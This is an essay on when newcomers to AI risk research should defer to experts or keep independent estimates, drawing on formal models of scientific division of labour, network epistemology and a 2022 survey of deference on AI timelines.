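The best split is 12 people on A and 8 on B, even though everyone thinks A is twice as likely to work. If nineteen people are already on A, Ines joining them would raise the field's chance of success by about 0.2 percentage points, while her working on B would raise it by 6. She can agree with Walter that A is more likely to work and still contribute much more by working on B.

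Kitcher worked out the general rule for cases like this, in which at most one approach can succeed and each extra person adds less than the one before. With *N* people, probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and a constant *k* that measures how quickly an approach responds to effort, the best number on the first approach is

(*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*.

Here *k* is −ln 0.8, or 0.223, and the formula gives 11.6. It also implies that the better approach should have ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/*k* more people than the other, which is about three regardless of the field's size, so a field of a hundred should split 52 to 48.

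The case for spreading out depends heavily on *k*. If each researcher's chance of success were 2% instead of 20%, A should have 34 more people than B, so a field of twenty should put everybody on A. Work on B becomes valuable when A is crowded relative to how hard the problem is. Someone who thinks that research on AI risk has barely begun, and that twenty people would make little progress on any approach, could accept this reasoning and still want everyone on the leading one.

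Discussions in effective altruism often assume that people should put all their resources into the top-ranked option, a rule known as argmax. Gavin Leech's EA Forum post *We can do better than argmax* (2022) develops an idea of Jan Kulveit's into a case against this rule. Leech observes that people already depart from it when following it would be foolish, but without a principle for doing so. He prefers a kind of softmax, which gives the largest share to the top option and smaller shares to the others according to how promising they look. He thinks this works better when a whole community is working together, when some opportunities are short-lived or not yet known, and when some actors are large.

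The standard softmax formula gives each option a share proportional to e^(*v*/*T*), where *v* is its estimated value and *T*, the "temperature", sets how evenly to spread. If the values are 0.6 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.74 gives the 12 to 8 split, while 0.1 gives 19 to 1. How widely a field should spread its researchers depends on how quickly each approach becomes crowded, which softmax doesn't account for, so Kitcher's calculation has to come first.

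### When the shared source rules an idea out

The twenty researchers could divide their work well because they all gave B a 30% chance. Suppose 30% is right, but they take their beliefs from a single expert who underrates B. The expert still gives A 60%, so the probability missing from B goes to "neither". A coordinator then assigns the researchers as would be best if the expert were right.

| Chance the expert gives B | People the coordinator puts on B | Field's actual chance of success |
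|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 4 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 |

If an expert gives B a sixth of its true chance, some people will still work on it. The field's chance of success falls by only five percentage points, because the first few people on a neglected approach add so much. If he gives B no chance, nobody has any reason to work on it, so nobody will produce the evidence that could show he is wrong.

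This makes the difference between heavy and complete deference more important than it was for accuracy. In the earlier examples, a newcomer who gave an expert a weight of 1 instead of 0.9 lost almost no accuracy. Suppose each newcomer would give B 30% on her own judgment and the expert gives it zero. With a weight of 0.9 on the expert, they all give B 3%, so three people work on it and the field has a 73% chance of success. With a weight of 1, nobody works on B and the chance is 59%.

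Copying can also make a field too sure of its favoured idea. In Kitcher's version of the problem, there are two rival theories, one of which is true. A community gains, say, 1 if everyone works on the true theory and loses 1 if everyone works on the false one. If it divides, it may settle the question correctly, for a smaller gain of perhaps 0.5, or it may gain nothing. Suppose a true theory has a 50% chance of overcoming its problems with part of the workforce. Dividing is then worth 0.25, while uniting behind the more probable theory is worth its probability minus the other's.

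At Kitcher's odds of 51 to 49, uniting behind the favoured idea has an expected value of 0.02, so the community should divide its effort. At 90 to 10, the expected value is 0.8, so everyone should work on the favoured idea. If the evidence supports only 51% confidence, but people reach 90% by counting each other's agreement as new evidence, they will unite, expecting 0.8 but getting 0.02 on average.

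### Credit as a reason to spread out

People may not choose their projects for the field's benefit, but Kitcher argued that ambition can sometimes divide them among approaches nearly as well. Suppose whoever makes an approach succeed wins a prize, and everyone working on that approach is equally likely to be the winner. If all twenty people work on A, each has a 3% chance of the prize. Ines can double her chance to 6% by moving to B. Others follow until fifteen are on A and five are on B, when nobody can gain by moving. The field's chance of success is then 78%, close to the best possible 81%.

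Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, extended this argument in 2003 to the priority rule, by which scientists give credit for a discovery only to whoever makes it first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the rule could lead to an even better division of labour. Under this rule, a scientist who joins a crowded approach has more rivals who might make the discovery before her.

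Kevin Zollman objected in 2018 that both arguments compare credit-seekers with an odd kind of truth-seeker, one who wants to find the truth herself. Someone who simply wants the truth found doesn't mind who finds it, so she will work wherever she adds most. Ines reasoned this way when she compared 0.2 points with 6. This reasoning requires knowing how many people already work on each approach, which newcomers often don't know.

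Prize-seekers are also quicker than selfless researchers to give up on an idea that a shared source underrates. When everyone else is on A, a selfless researcher in the example moves to B if she gives it at least about a 1% chance, while a prize-seeker moves only if she gives it at least about 15%, because she compares B with her share of the prize on A.

Kitcher also considered approaches that need a critical mass. Suppose an approach needs eight people to reach its full chance of success, which is 60% for A and 30% for B. With fewer than eight, the chance is a fraction 3*x*² − 2*x*³ of the full chance, where *x* is the number of people divided by eight. If all twenty people are on A, each has a 3% chance of the prize. One person who moves to B has a 1.3% chance, two who move together have 2.3% each, and three have about 3.2% each, so it takes three to gain by moving. Without coordination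 nobody moves, and the field's chance of success stays at 60%, although a 12 to 8 split would raise it to 90%. Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory head to move a whole team at once. A newcomer who works alone on an unpopular idea may achieve little because the idea lacks a critical mass, even if the field would benefit from a team on it.

Credit also has drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes later models in which the priority rule discourages people from repeating each other's experiments and rewards fast, sloppy work. Kitcher's prize goes to an approach that visibly succeeds, but in AI risk nobody can yet tell which research has prevented a catastrophe, so credit goes to work that senior people think well of. If those people have all deferred to Walter, credit will lead newcomers to A.

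### Hearing less from each other

A field can also drop a good idea when nobody defers and everybody reasons well about the evidence. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to study how this happens.

Suppose ten doctors know that an old treatment works for 50% of patients. A new one works for 50.1%, but all they know is that the figure is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new treatment is better. In every round, she gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment she thinks is better, then updates her confidence by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence), using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. Only doctors who use the new treatment produce evidence about it, so if all ten come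 to think it is worse, they never find out that it is better.

When all ten doctors see each other's results, a run of bad luck can turn them all away from the better treatment at once. When the doctors form a ring, in which each sees the results of only two neighbours, the unlucky results discourage a few of them while the others keep testing it. In Zollman's simulations, the ring settled on the better treatment more often but took longer. He concluded that communities are sometimes more reliable when their members know less about each other's results, and that reliability trades off against speed.

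Strong convictions, like poor communication, can keep a group from dropping an idea too early. In a second version of the model, published in 2010, doctors with very firm starting opinions do best when they all see one another's results, because no single result can turn them all against a treatment. When doctors are both firm and poorly connected, many groups fail to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman therefore valued temporary diversity that lasts long enough to give each idea a fair test.

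His historical example was stomach ulcers. Researchers had suggested in the nineteenth century that bacteria might cause them, and others had blamed excess acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined samples from over 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. On the usual account, his study led almost everyone to drop the bacterial hypothesis for more than twenty years. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won the 2005 Nobel Prize for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers. Research on acid had led to treatments that relieved the symptoms, but it had not tested the bacterial hypothesis, just as using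 the old treatment in the model yields no evidence about the new one.

*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology* (2021) questions this account, using a computer analysis of the literature to test how much Palmer's study mattered. It concludes that the case, the best-known one supporting the model, does not illustrate the harm of too much communication, and that other examples may be hard to find in the history of science.

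The model's results also depend on its settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran it with a wide range of values and found that the ring's advantage appeared only when learning was very hard. The next table shows what happens with ten doctors as the new treatment gets better. The middle column, calculated from the binomial distribution, gives the chance that results from 1,000 patients will make the better treatment look worse.

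| New treatment's true success rate | Chance that a batch misleads | Ring's advantage over full communication |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | Largest of the three |
| 51% | 25% | Under 2 percentage points |
| 52.5% | 5% | None |

In Zollman's setting, a batch of 1,000 patients points to the better treatment only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Once the treatments differ by 2.5 points, misleading batches are too rare to put everyone off the better one. In bigger groups, the ring's advantage also shrinks and it takes longer to reach an answer. With a hundred doctors and a 50.1% success rate, full communication led to the right answer 99.12% of the time in an average of 20 rounds, while the ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

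Other changes to the model reverse the result. If each doctor often tries the treatment she thinks is worse, full communication does better than the ring. It also does better when one member is biased and tries to persuade the others to use a bad treatment, because they need plenty of honest data to outweigh his.

Work on AI risk might well fall within the narrow range where Rosenstock and colleagues found an advantage for the ring, since it meets their three conditions: the field is small, its data are scarce, and its rival approaches are hard to tell apart. But the simulated doctors see whether each patient recovers, whereas researchers trying to prevent a future catastrophe get no such results, so the simulated percentages can't be applied to them.

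Even where the advantage is real, keeping people uninformed is a poor way to get it. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it means withholding data when data are scarce. They would rather have some people be stubborn or keep testing unpromising theories, along with stricter standards for how much evidence should settle a question. Then everyone can see all the data, and the field doesn't drop ideas too early. So Ines can read everything Walter writes, as long as somebody keeps testing the alternatives.

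Newcomers can also keep a field varied by being less selective about whom they copy. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members each copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. Newcomers who each copy someone better than themselves improve without all adopting the best researcher's ideas.

### Good learners who form a poor group

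Kitcher's chemists and Zollman's doctors reason sensibly as individuals but do badly as a group. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) proved in *The Independence Thesis* that, in a very general setting, rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones.

In their model, scientists in a network repeatedly choose among several options, such as research methods, and see their own results and their neighbours'. A way of choosing is good if its user's chance of picking the best option approaches 1 as the rounds go on. A scientist who rotated through every option forever would learn which was best, but she would not meet this criterion because she would still spend most of her time on the others.

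They set out four versions of this standard.

| Criterion | What it applies to | Who must settle on the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent in isolation | One method | A person who uses it alone |
| Convergent in an isolated group | A set of methods | Everyone, in any connected network where people use only these methods and each method has a user |
| Universally convergent | One method | Anyone who uses it, whatever the people around her do |
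| Group universally convergent | A set of methods | Everyone who uses one of them, in any network where each method has a user and the users are linked through each other |

The first two criteria are independent. Some methods that work for a person alone fail when a whole group uses them, and some sets of methods work for a group although none would work for a person alone. Meeting either criterion does not guarantee meeting its universal version. But if every method in a set is universally convergent, the set always meets the fourth criterion. Individual and group standards therefore give different results only for methods that depend on what other people are doing.

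Good learners can form a poor group. Suppose that in round *n*, a learner picks the option with the best average so far, except that with probability 1/*n*^*k* she tries a different one. Here *k* is the number of people whose results she sees, including herself. Now suppose there are two options, and after ten rounds the better one has failed every time anyone tried it, while the worse one has succeeded at least once. She will keep choosing the worse option until she happens to try the other one.

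A learner on her own explores with probability 1/*n*. From round eleven, the chance that she has still not explored by round *N* is

(10/11) × (11/12) × … × ((*N* − 1)/*N*) = 10/*N*,

which shrinks towards zero, so she is certain to try the better option again sooner or later. When two such learners share results, each explores with probability 1/*n*². The chance that one of them never explores again is then 10/11, and the chance that neither does is 100/121, or 83%. Both of them would have found the right answer alone, and together they will probably stay wrong forever.

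Mayo-Wilson and colleagues argue that a scientist does not need an artificial rule to explore less when other people are around. She will do so if she adjusts her exploration to how much evidence she has relative to the number of experiments she has done herself, which is a natural thing to do. A newcomer who does not look into the alternatives because she thinks the field already has is doing roughly this.

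In the opposite case, each learner has a favourite option. In round *n* she tries her favourite with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise picks whatever has done best so far. On her own she never tries anything except her favourite, because an option she has not tried has no successes. But if every option is some learner's favourite, and these learners are linked through each other, the whole group settles on the best option. The learner who favours the best option keeps testing it, her neighbours see it doing well, and their neighbours learn from them. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues think this resembles much of cognitive psychology, where researchers stick to a preferred theory but can change it when the evidence against it is strong.

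Each option needs someone in the group who favours it, and deference can leave some options with no one. If twenty newcomers would have favoured a range of options but all adopt Walter's favourite, they still follow the same sensible rule, but nobody tests the option he overlooked.

A third kind of learner chooses each option with a probability proportional to the total success she has seen from it. Alone, she ends up choosing the best one. But suppose that each attempt yields between 1 and 2 units, and that she also sees the results of two open-minded colleagues and of seven others who always choose the same inferior option. Each round, the seven add at least 7 units to that option's total, while she and the other two can add at most 6 to all the other options combined. However long she continues, she will choose the inferior option at least about 54% of the time.

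A newcomer makes a mistake if she judges research directions by how many impressive papers each has produced, without dividing by the number of attempts. A direction with more people working on it will have more papers even if it is no better. Success rates would correct this, but they are hard to calculate when few people publish their failures.

These proofs assume that results keep coming indefinitely, and they set no limit on how long a good group may take to find the best option. A field that expects transformative AI within ten or twenty years may not have time to wait for one advocate's results to reach everyone else.

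## Keeping one's own estimate separate from one's belief

People can exchange estimates in an afternoon, while results from a neglected approach can take years to reach everyone in a field. Newcomers could report their own estimates to the field and still defer in what they believe. Ines would report her independent impression, 2050, and believe whatever date she got by combining everyone's reports. If people can do this, her accuracy no longer conflicts with the field's.

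### Twenty reports and one expert

Suppose each of the twenty newcomers in the worked example reports what she would have estimated without the expert, and the expert reports his own estimate once. The average of the newcomers' reports has an error of 0.45, as before, against the expert's 1. The best weight on the expert is then 0.45/(0.45 + 1), or 0.31, and the pooled answer has an error of

0.31² × 1 + 0.69² × 0.45 = 0.31.

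The field could already reach 0.31 if every newcomer deferred at a weight of 0.31, but each newcomer then had to hold a much worse belief than she could have had. She can now believe the pooled answer because she keeps her own estimate separate from her belief.

| What the newcomers do | Each newcomer's error | Error of the field's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Report and believe their own estimates | 9.00 | 0.45 |
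| Report and believe a mix with a weight of 0.31 on the expert | 4.38 | 0.31 |
| Report and believe a mix with a weight of 0.9 on the expert | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Report their own estimates and believe the pooled answer | 0.31 | 0.31 |

This works only if the reports leave out the expert's view. If ten of the newcomers instead report beliefs that give his view a weight of 0.9, and the person pooling the reports doesn't know this, the error rises to 0.49. It could have been 0.47 if those ten had sent nothing.

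She also needs a rough idea of how good the expert is. Counting all 21 people equally does little harm if the newcomers' errors are independent. But if they have all read the same things, their shared errors outweigh the expert's estimate, as they did in the open conversation, and newcomers would do better to ignore the pool and believe him.

### Belief and acceptance

Reporting 2050 while believing 2038 need not be dishonest, though it may look that way. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén explains why in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020), using Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. To believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to have a policy of treating it as given in a particular context. People can't easily choose their beliefs, but they can choose what to accept, and they can choose differently in different settings.

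For example, a patient may want a second opinion from a doctor who already knows the first doctor's diagnosis. The second doctor can set that diagnosis aside and say what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if she thinks her colleague is more likely to be right. Similarly, jurors have to disregard hearsay when they reach a verdict, whatever they privately think of it.

Dellsén thinks experts should be independent in what they accept when they speak as experts. Zagzebski argues that people who trust themselves must trust their equals. Dellsén can grant this because her argument is about belief rather than acceptance.

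An expert is independent, or autonomous, about a claim in his sense to the extent that other people's attitudes to it don't directly influence hers. Ines can work with Walter and keep her autonomy if she learns from his arguments, because that influence is indirect, but if she defers to him, his influence is direct. Autonomy comes in degrees and can differ from one claim to the next. A marine biologist can make up her own mind about how salmon hatch in Iceland and take her colleagues' word on most of the rest of marine biology.

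Barnett describes a similar state in *Six Roles for Inclination*. You get 3 on a maths problem, but the answer key says 4. You check your work and still get 3. You now believe the answer is 4, but you are still *inclined* toward 3. For Barnett, an inclination is a judgment based on your own assessment of the evidence, with other people's opinions set aside. This is nearly the same as an independent impression.

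He warns against defining an inclination as what you would have believed if you had never heard those opinions. For example, his character Ash, who belongs to a logic team, panics and comes up with nothing when she works alone. When her teammates are there, she reaches answers of her own, and those are her inclinations.

### Agreement as evidence

Dellsén wants experts to be autonomous because their agreement is then better evidence. He starts from the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell's idea that a theory is better supported when unrelated kinds of evidence point to it, applies this to testimony, and then offers a proof.

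Take two groups of experts and a hypothesis *H*. Dellsén measures a group's dependence by dividing the probability that all its members accept *H* by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. A value of 1 means they are independent, and a higher value means they tend to accept *H* together. He assumes that each member of one group is as likely to accept *H* as the matching member of the other. He also assumes that when *H* is true, the two groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously. By Bayes' theorem,

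P(*H* | all accept) = P(*H*) × P(all accept | *H*) / P(all accept).

The top line is the same for both groups. The bottom line is larger for the dependent group because its members agree more often, so their agreement is weaker evidence for *H*.

Suppose each group has two experts, *H* has a 50% chance of being true, and each expert accepts it half the time. The two autonomous experts both accept *H* 30% of the time, and the two dependent experts both accept it 40% of the time. When *H* is true, each pair has a 50% chance of accepting it together, so *H* is true and accepted by both experts 25% of the time. If both autonomous experts accept *H*, its probability is therefore 0.25/0.30, or about 83%. If both dependent experts accept it, the probability is 0.25/0.40, or about 63%.

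A critic of the proof objects that the result depends entirely on the assumption about true hypotheses. The dependent pair agree more often overall, so if they agree no more often when *H* is true, all their extra agreement must come when *H* is false. If the two pairs are instead equally likely (20%) to agree when *H* is false, the autonomous pair's agreement makes *H* 67% likely (0.20/0.30) and the dependent pair's makes it 75% likely (0.30/0.40), which reverses the result.

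The critic concludes that no purely formal proof of this kind can succeed. One can't infer how often people are right from how often they agree, so the argument also needs a claim about how people go wrong.

Copying can make people agree on truths more often while making their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose each of two people accepts a true hypothesis 70% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. If they judge independently, they both accept 49% of truths and 9% of falsehoods, so their agreement makes a hypothesis that started at even odds 84% likely. If one copies the other, they both accept 70% of truths and 30% of falsehoods, so their agreement makes it only 70% likely. Copying raises their agreement on truths by a factor of 1.4 and on falsehoods by a factor of 3.3. A second version of Dellsén's result covers this case, since it allows the dependent group to agree on truths more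 often, provided that its overall agreement rises by a larger factor.

The critic's own argument for autonomy is that it improves scrutiny. An expert who accepts *H* just because another does won't raise the objections that only she would have seen. Groups that examine a hypothesis from more points of view should therefore be less likely to accept it when it is false. The experts must also differ from each other, because ten with identical skills and knowledge who all decide for themselves are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. For example, three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve judging a policy's long-term effect on unemployment would miss more than a group of one of them, an experimental economist and a sociologist who works with statistics.

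This conclusion is more modest than Dellsén's. Closer scrutiny will also stop a group from agreeing on some truths, so agreement becomes better evidence only if scrutiny prevents agreement on falsehoods more effectively than agreement on truths. Contact between experts can also help, since one person's argument may let another rule out an alternative that neither could have ruled out alone.

According to the scrutiny argument, newcomers add value through what each of them knows that the others don't, which again favours people from other fields over people who share a reading list.

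### Whether newcomers are the right people to ask

In a later paper, *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves* (2021), Dellsén asks why anyone should work something out when somebody at least as reliable has already done it. He answers that doing so benefits other people. About 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are contributing to global warming. If a few powerful scientists had proposed the idea and everyone else had accepted it on their word, the agreement of thousands would give the public no more reason to believe it than the agreement of those few. The consensus is good evidence because climate scientists mostly evaluated the theory themselves.

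He limits this duty to people whom others consult as experts on the topic. He thinks everyone else should defer, and his argument depends on their doing so, because a reliable consensus is useful only if somebody relies on it.

Ines hardly meets that standard on the question of when transformative AI will arrive. Few people would consult someone with three months' reading, and Dellsén's argument concerns experts who are about as reliable as each other. But the funder does ask her, on the fellowship form. If the funder reads her answer only to see how she reasons, it affects nobody else's beliefs. If the funder averages the answers, Ines is one of the people consulted, and averaging twenty newcomers' estimates with independent errors of 9 gives a more accurate result than averaging two experts' estimates.

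Autonomy depends on the claim, so she may also qualify on narrow questions long before broad ones. After a month of testing one interpretability method on one model, she may know more than Walter about whether it works on that model.

Matheson, in *Why Think for Yourself?* (2022), doubts that a novice's inquiry does much for anyone else. In his view, one more beginner looking into a question won't improve society's position if the experts agree, and won't settle the question if they disagree. The worked example supports him about any single newcomer. The pooled error is 0.321 with nineteen newcomers and 0.310 with twenty, so the twentieth reduces it by about 0.011, or by 0.001 if the newcomers' errors have a correlation of 0.3.

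Barnett's logic team has the same structure. Five players vote on each problem. Violet, the star, is right 90% of the time, and Ash and the other three are each right 75% of the time, independently. If everyone votes for their own answer, the majority is right about 93% of the time, but if everyone copies Violet, it is right 90% of the time. If only Ash copied Violet, the team's accuracy would not change. The same is true of the other three, so each has an excuse to copy. But if two players copy Violet, her answer always has three votes and the team's accuracy falls to 90%.

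Barnett adds that copying is better if Violet makes mistakes only on advanced problems that Ash can't do anyway. This matters for AI risk, because if Walter's mistakes are about the hardest parts of the subject, newcomers will not catch them by voting for their own answers.

### Keeping an odd method

Separate reports prevent newcomers from copying each other's conclusions, but newcomers can still adopt each other's methods. In Daoust's puzzle about the erratic juror, nobody sees anyone else's vote, so every vote is already an independent impression. The conflict between individual and group still appears.

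In a smaller version of the earlier jury example, three jurors judge five guilty defendants. William and Harry are each right about three, and Melania, who is more erratic, is right about two, but the majority convicts four. When Melania adopts more reliable methods, she is right about three, but the majority convicts only three.

Melania can avoid the conflict by keeping her vote separate from her belief. If she keeps voting by her old methods but believes whatever the majority decides, her beliefs are right about four defendants, one more than if she relied on her improved methods. Her public record, however, remains the worst on the jury.

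Daoust also calculates how much Melania gains from using each method where it works best when she can only sometimes tell ordinary cases from special ones. Suppose 70% of cases are ordinary. Her own methods are right 20% of the time on ordinary cases and 60% on special ones, while the regular methods are right 55% and 50% of the time. She can tell which kind of case she faces only half the time. If she uses the regular methods when unsure, she is right 55% of the time overall. If she uses her own, she is right only 44% of the time overall, but her accuracy on special cases is 60% instead of 55%, and those may be the cases where the jury needs her. Being able to tell the cases apart some of the time therefore reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

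Training people to reason alike also lets them use each other's conclusions without checking them, if the methods they share are reliable. They can then divide up the work of gathering evidence and thinking about it. Daoust takes this point from the philosophers Dogramaci and Horowitz. A field that teaches every newcomer one way of thinking gains this advantage but may lose people like Melania.

### Who does the work

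Forming an impression takes months, but once a pooled answer exists, anyone can adopt it without doing that work. If Ines contributes no estimate of her own, the error of the pooled answer she adopts rises only from 0.31 to 0.32. If all twenty withhold their estimates for this reason, the pool contains only the expert's estimate and its error is 1.

Matheson gives Ines selfish reasons to do the work anyway. One is understanding. His logic student Dana knows from her professor that a certain rule is valid, but sees why only when she thinks it through. Another is the ability to handle new evidence. His character Bill believes, on a reliable person's word, that butter is healthier than margarine, and then hears that a set of studies has serious flaws. He can't tell whether to change his mind because he doesn't know whether his informant relied on those studies. Ines would be in the same position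 if she had copied Walter's estimate of 2035 and then read that a trend in computing power had slowed.

Inquiry can be useful even when it fails. In Matheson's example, Carl reads the climate literature, can't follow the statistics and defers as before, but he now knows what the debate is about. An inquirer may also happen to find the answer to another question, or learn how limited her own abilities are.

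Dellsén disputes part of this. A student can learn from a teacher how an epidemic's spread depends on the numbers of susceptible and infected people, and fully understand the connection, without asking whether the teacher is right. If so, Ines could get much of what Matheson promises by studying Walter's reasoning closely without judging it. She would understand his forecast very well but have no estimate of her own to report. The private rewards therefore encourage newcomers to study, but only some of that study produces the independent judgment the field lacks.

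### Saying it out loud

A newcomer who has formed her own estimate may still not want to report it. In the worked example, her estimate has an average error of 9, while the belief she forms by deferring has an error of 0.90. If she is rewarded for accuracy or for sounding sensible, and can give only one number, she will report her belief.

A commenter on *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA*, a forum post about effective altruism, wrote that it is hard to think independently about alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) without feeling like a fool. The commenter wanted people to risk looking foolish sometimes, in case everyone was going along with a mistake. Ines risks less embarrassment if the form has one box for her own estimate and another for her belief. By writing 2050 in one and 2038 in the other, she shows that she knows what Walter thinks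 and has taken it into account.

Modest people have the most to add by reporting their own estimates. Barnett imagines two equally good doctors, Ash and Violet, who disagree about a patient. When they learn of the disagreement, Ash suspends judgment, while Violet sticks to her diagnosis. A patient who combines their beliefs will side with Violet, because her opinion has counted twice, once as her own and once through its effect on Ash. If the patient had asked for each doctor's independent assessment, the two would have cancelled out. Likewise, when people in a field report only their beliefs, the views of stubborn people get extra weight.

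### Two numbers that drift together

Ines knew Walter's forecast before she made her own. The EA Forum's entry on independent impressions quotes a worry that it is hard to tell whether a view picked up long ago is one's impression or one's belief. After a year among people who expect transformative AI in the mid-2030s, Ines may sincerely report 2040 as her own impression without knowing how she arrived at it.

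Barnett's test is whether the justification for the new judgment depends on the other person's opinion. Suppose Ash sees that Violet disagrees, rechecks her own working, finds a mistake and gets Violet's answer. Ash's inclination has properly changed, because her reasons are now her own even though Violet prompted the check. This seems right for a single case, but if Ines rechecks her reasoning only when she disagrees with Walter, she will find the mistakes that moved her estimates away from his and miss the ones that moved them closer. Her estimates would then gradually move toward his even if every correction passed Barnett's test.

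The harm depends on how far the impressions drift toward the expert's estimate. Suppose every newcomer's reported impression has moved some fraction of the way there, and the person pooling the reports still gives the expert a separate weight of 0.31.

| How far the impressions have moved toward the expert | Error of the pooled answer |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.31 |
| Three tenths of the way | 0.37 |
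| Half of the way | 0.48 |
| Nine tenths of the way | 0.87 |

The arrangement is worthwhile even if newcomers don't keep their own estimates perfectly separate from their beliefs. At the halfway point, the pooled answer's error is still about half the 0.90 that a newcomer could reach by deferring on her own.

Arguments are harder to deal with than numbers. Under Dellsén's definition, Walter can influence Ines by argument as much as he likes, as long as she evaluates the arguments herself. So newcomers who all pick up the same flaw from one of his essays still count as autonomous, although their errors are correlated.

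Some arguments also depend on testimony. In another of Barnett's examples, Ash has to say whether a formula is a tautology. She correctly works out that it is true in every case, and she remembers that "tautology" means a logical truth. Then she sees that Violet thinks the formula isn't a tautology, and decides that the word probably means a contradiction. Her own reasoning now leads to Violet's answer. Barnett says that Ash's inclination hasn't changed, because her only evidence for the new definition is that Violet disagrees, and when she sets the disagreement aside she has no reason to accept that definition.

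The same thing could happen to Ines if she took Walter's figure for the growth of computing power and calculated a date from it. Most of the answer would be his, even though she did the arithmetic. To report a clean impression, she would have to trace each input to its source and ask whether she believes it for any reason other than that Walter does. Few people will do this for every input, and on a question as broad as AI risk nobody could do it completely.

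### Working on what one does not believe

Ines might keep her two numbers apart on a form and still find it hard to spend a year on a project she thinks is second best, though it is easier if her own impression favours the project. Barnett defends a minority answer to a well-known puzzle in decision theory because it seems right whenever he thinks the puzzle through, but he would probably bet on the majority's answer if he had to. He thinks people can hold philosophical views sincerely and even passionately in this way. Similarly, a commenter on MichaelA's post about independent impressions suggested that researchers may be more motivated when they work from their own impression, because they can see more clearly how the work would help.

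Impressions could therefore help divide the field's labour. In the earlier example with approaches A and B, twenty people who all worked on the approach they believed was likelier to succeed had a 59% chance of success. Suppose they still share that belief, but thirteen have impressions that favour A and seven have impressions that favour B. If each works on the approach her impression favours, the chance is 80%, close to the maximum of 81%. But impressions may not split this well, and people who learned the subject from the same sources may all lean toward A.

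The commenter also advised people to follow their all-things-considered belief when they have an incentive to, such as when they can get a job on the fashionable project but not on the one they independently think is most helpful. Newcomers who need a salary will often be in that position. They can still report their impressions, but the field will get little of the work those impressions would have led them to do.

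## Whom people defer to on AI risk, and the shared mistakes blamed on it

Nobody knows how many people in AI risk keep their own estimate separate from the belief they hold after deferring to others. In October 2022, Clarke suspected that few did. He thought that many people quoted AI timelines but only a small fraction had worked one out, and that the rest were treating each other's figures as independent evidence when they might all come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He worried that this would make the community overconfident in its timelines, and that people who mostly talked to each other would settle on similar ones for no good reason.

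One commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, had followed such a chain back to its source. In 2018, more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who turned out to be right about a year later. The people who repeated the claim were also right, but their agreement provided only about as much evidence as one person's opinion.

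### A survey from 2022

Clarke also posted a survey that anyone could answer, asking people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) summarised the answers of 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong.

Respondents most often named Ajeya Cotra and themselves, meaning their own independent impressions, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common answers, each named about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

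Some of these people rely on similar assumptions, so Clarke and McCaffary also counted them in clusters. They grouped Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano in a cluster named after Open Philanthropy, the large funder where Cotra wrote the report.

Clustering can greatly reduce the effective number of independent judgments. Suppose that, of 100 people, 30 copy one forecaster, four groups of 10 each copy a different one, and the other 30 make their own estimates. If all the errors are the same size and the sources are independent, the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, or about 7.5. If two of the less popular forecasters share the most popular one's errors, it falls to about 3.7. These shares are invented, but the survey had a similar pattern, with one dominant forecaster and others close to her.

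Clarke and McCaffary admit that their respondents were probably not representative, even of forum users. They didn't ask how much weight people gave to each source, and respondents may have distinguished deferring from having an impression in different ways. Readers pointed out that people like to say they have their own view, and that some of the less popular sources probably deferred to the popular ones. Either would mean that people deferred more than the survey found.

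The survey is now a historical record. It took place a month before ChatGPT came out, and it can't show whom newcomers follow today.

### Yudkowsky and the neglect of persuasion

Blaming deference for a shared mistake is fair only if the mistake is real and people would have been less likely to make it by judging for themselves. People can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence.

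In *The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that deference to Yudkowsky caused a correlated failure. He thinks Yudkowsky was the best strategic thinker on AI risk, and that his followers therefore put too much into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen took part in this mistake himself, working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, as a way of making AI safe. When people asked him in 2016 why he did this work, he gave a long technical justification. He now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics.

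Wei Dai, another long-standing writer on AI risk, replied that Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had been obvious at the time. He listed several, including the idea that a small team could win the race to build AGI while also doing the extra work to make it safe. Dai had argued against these views in posts and comments when Yudkowsky held them. He said that anyone planning a career in the field could have become an expert on such questions first.

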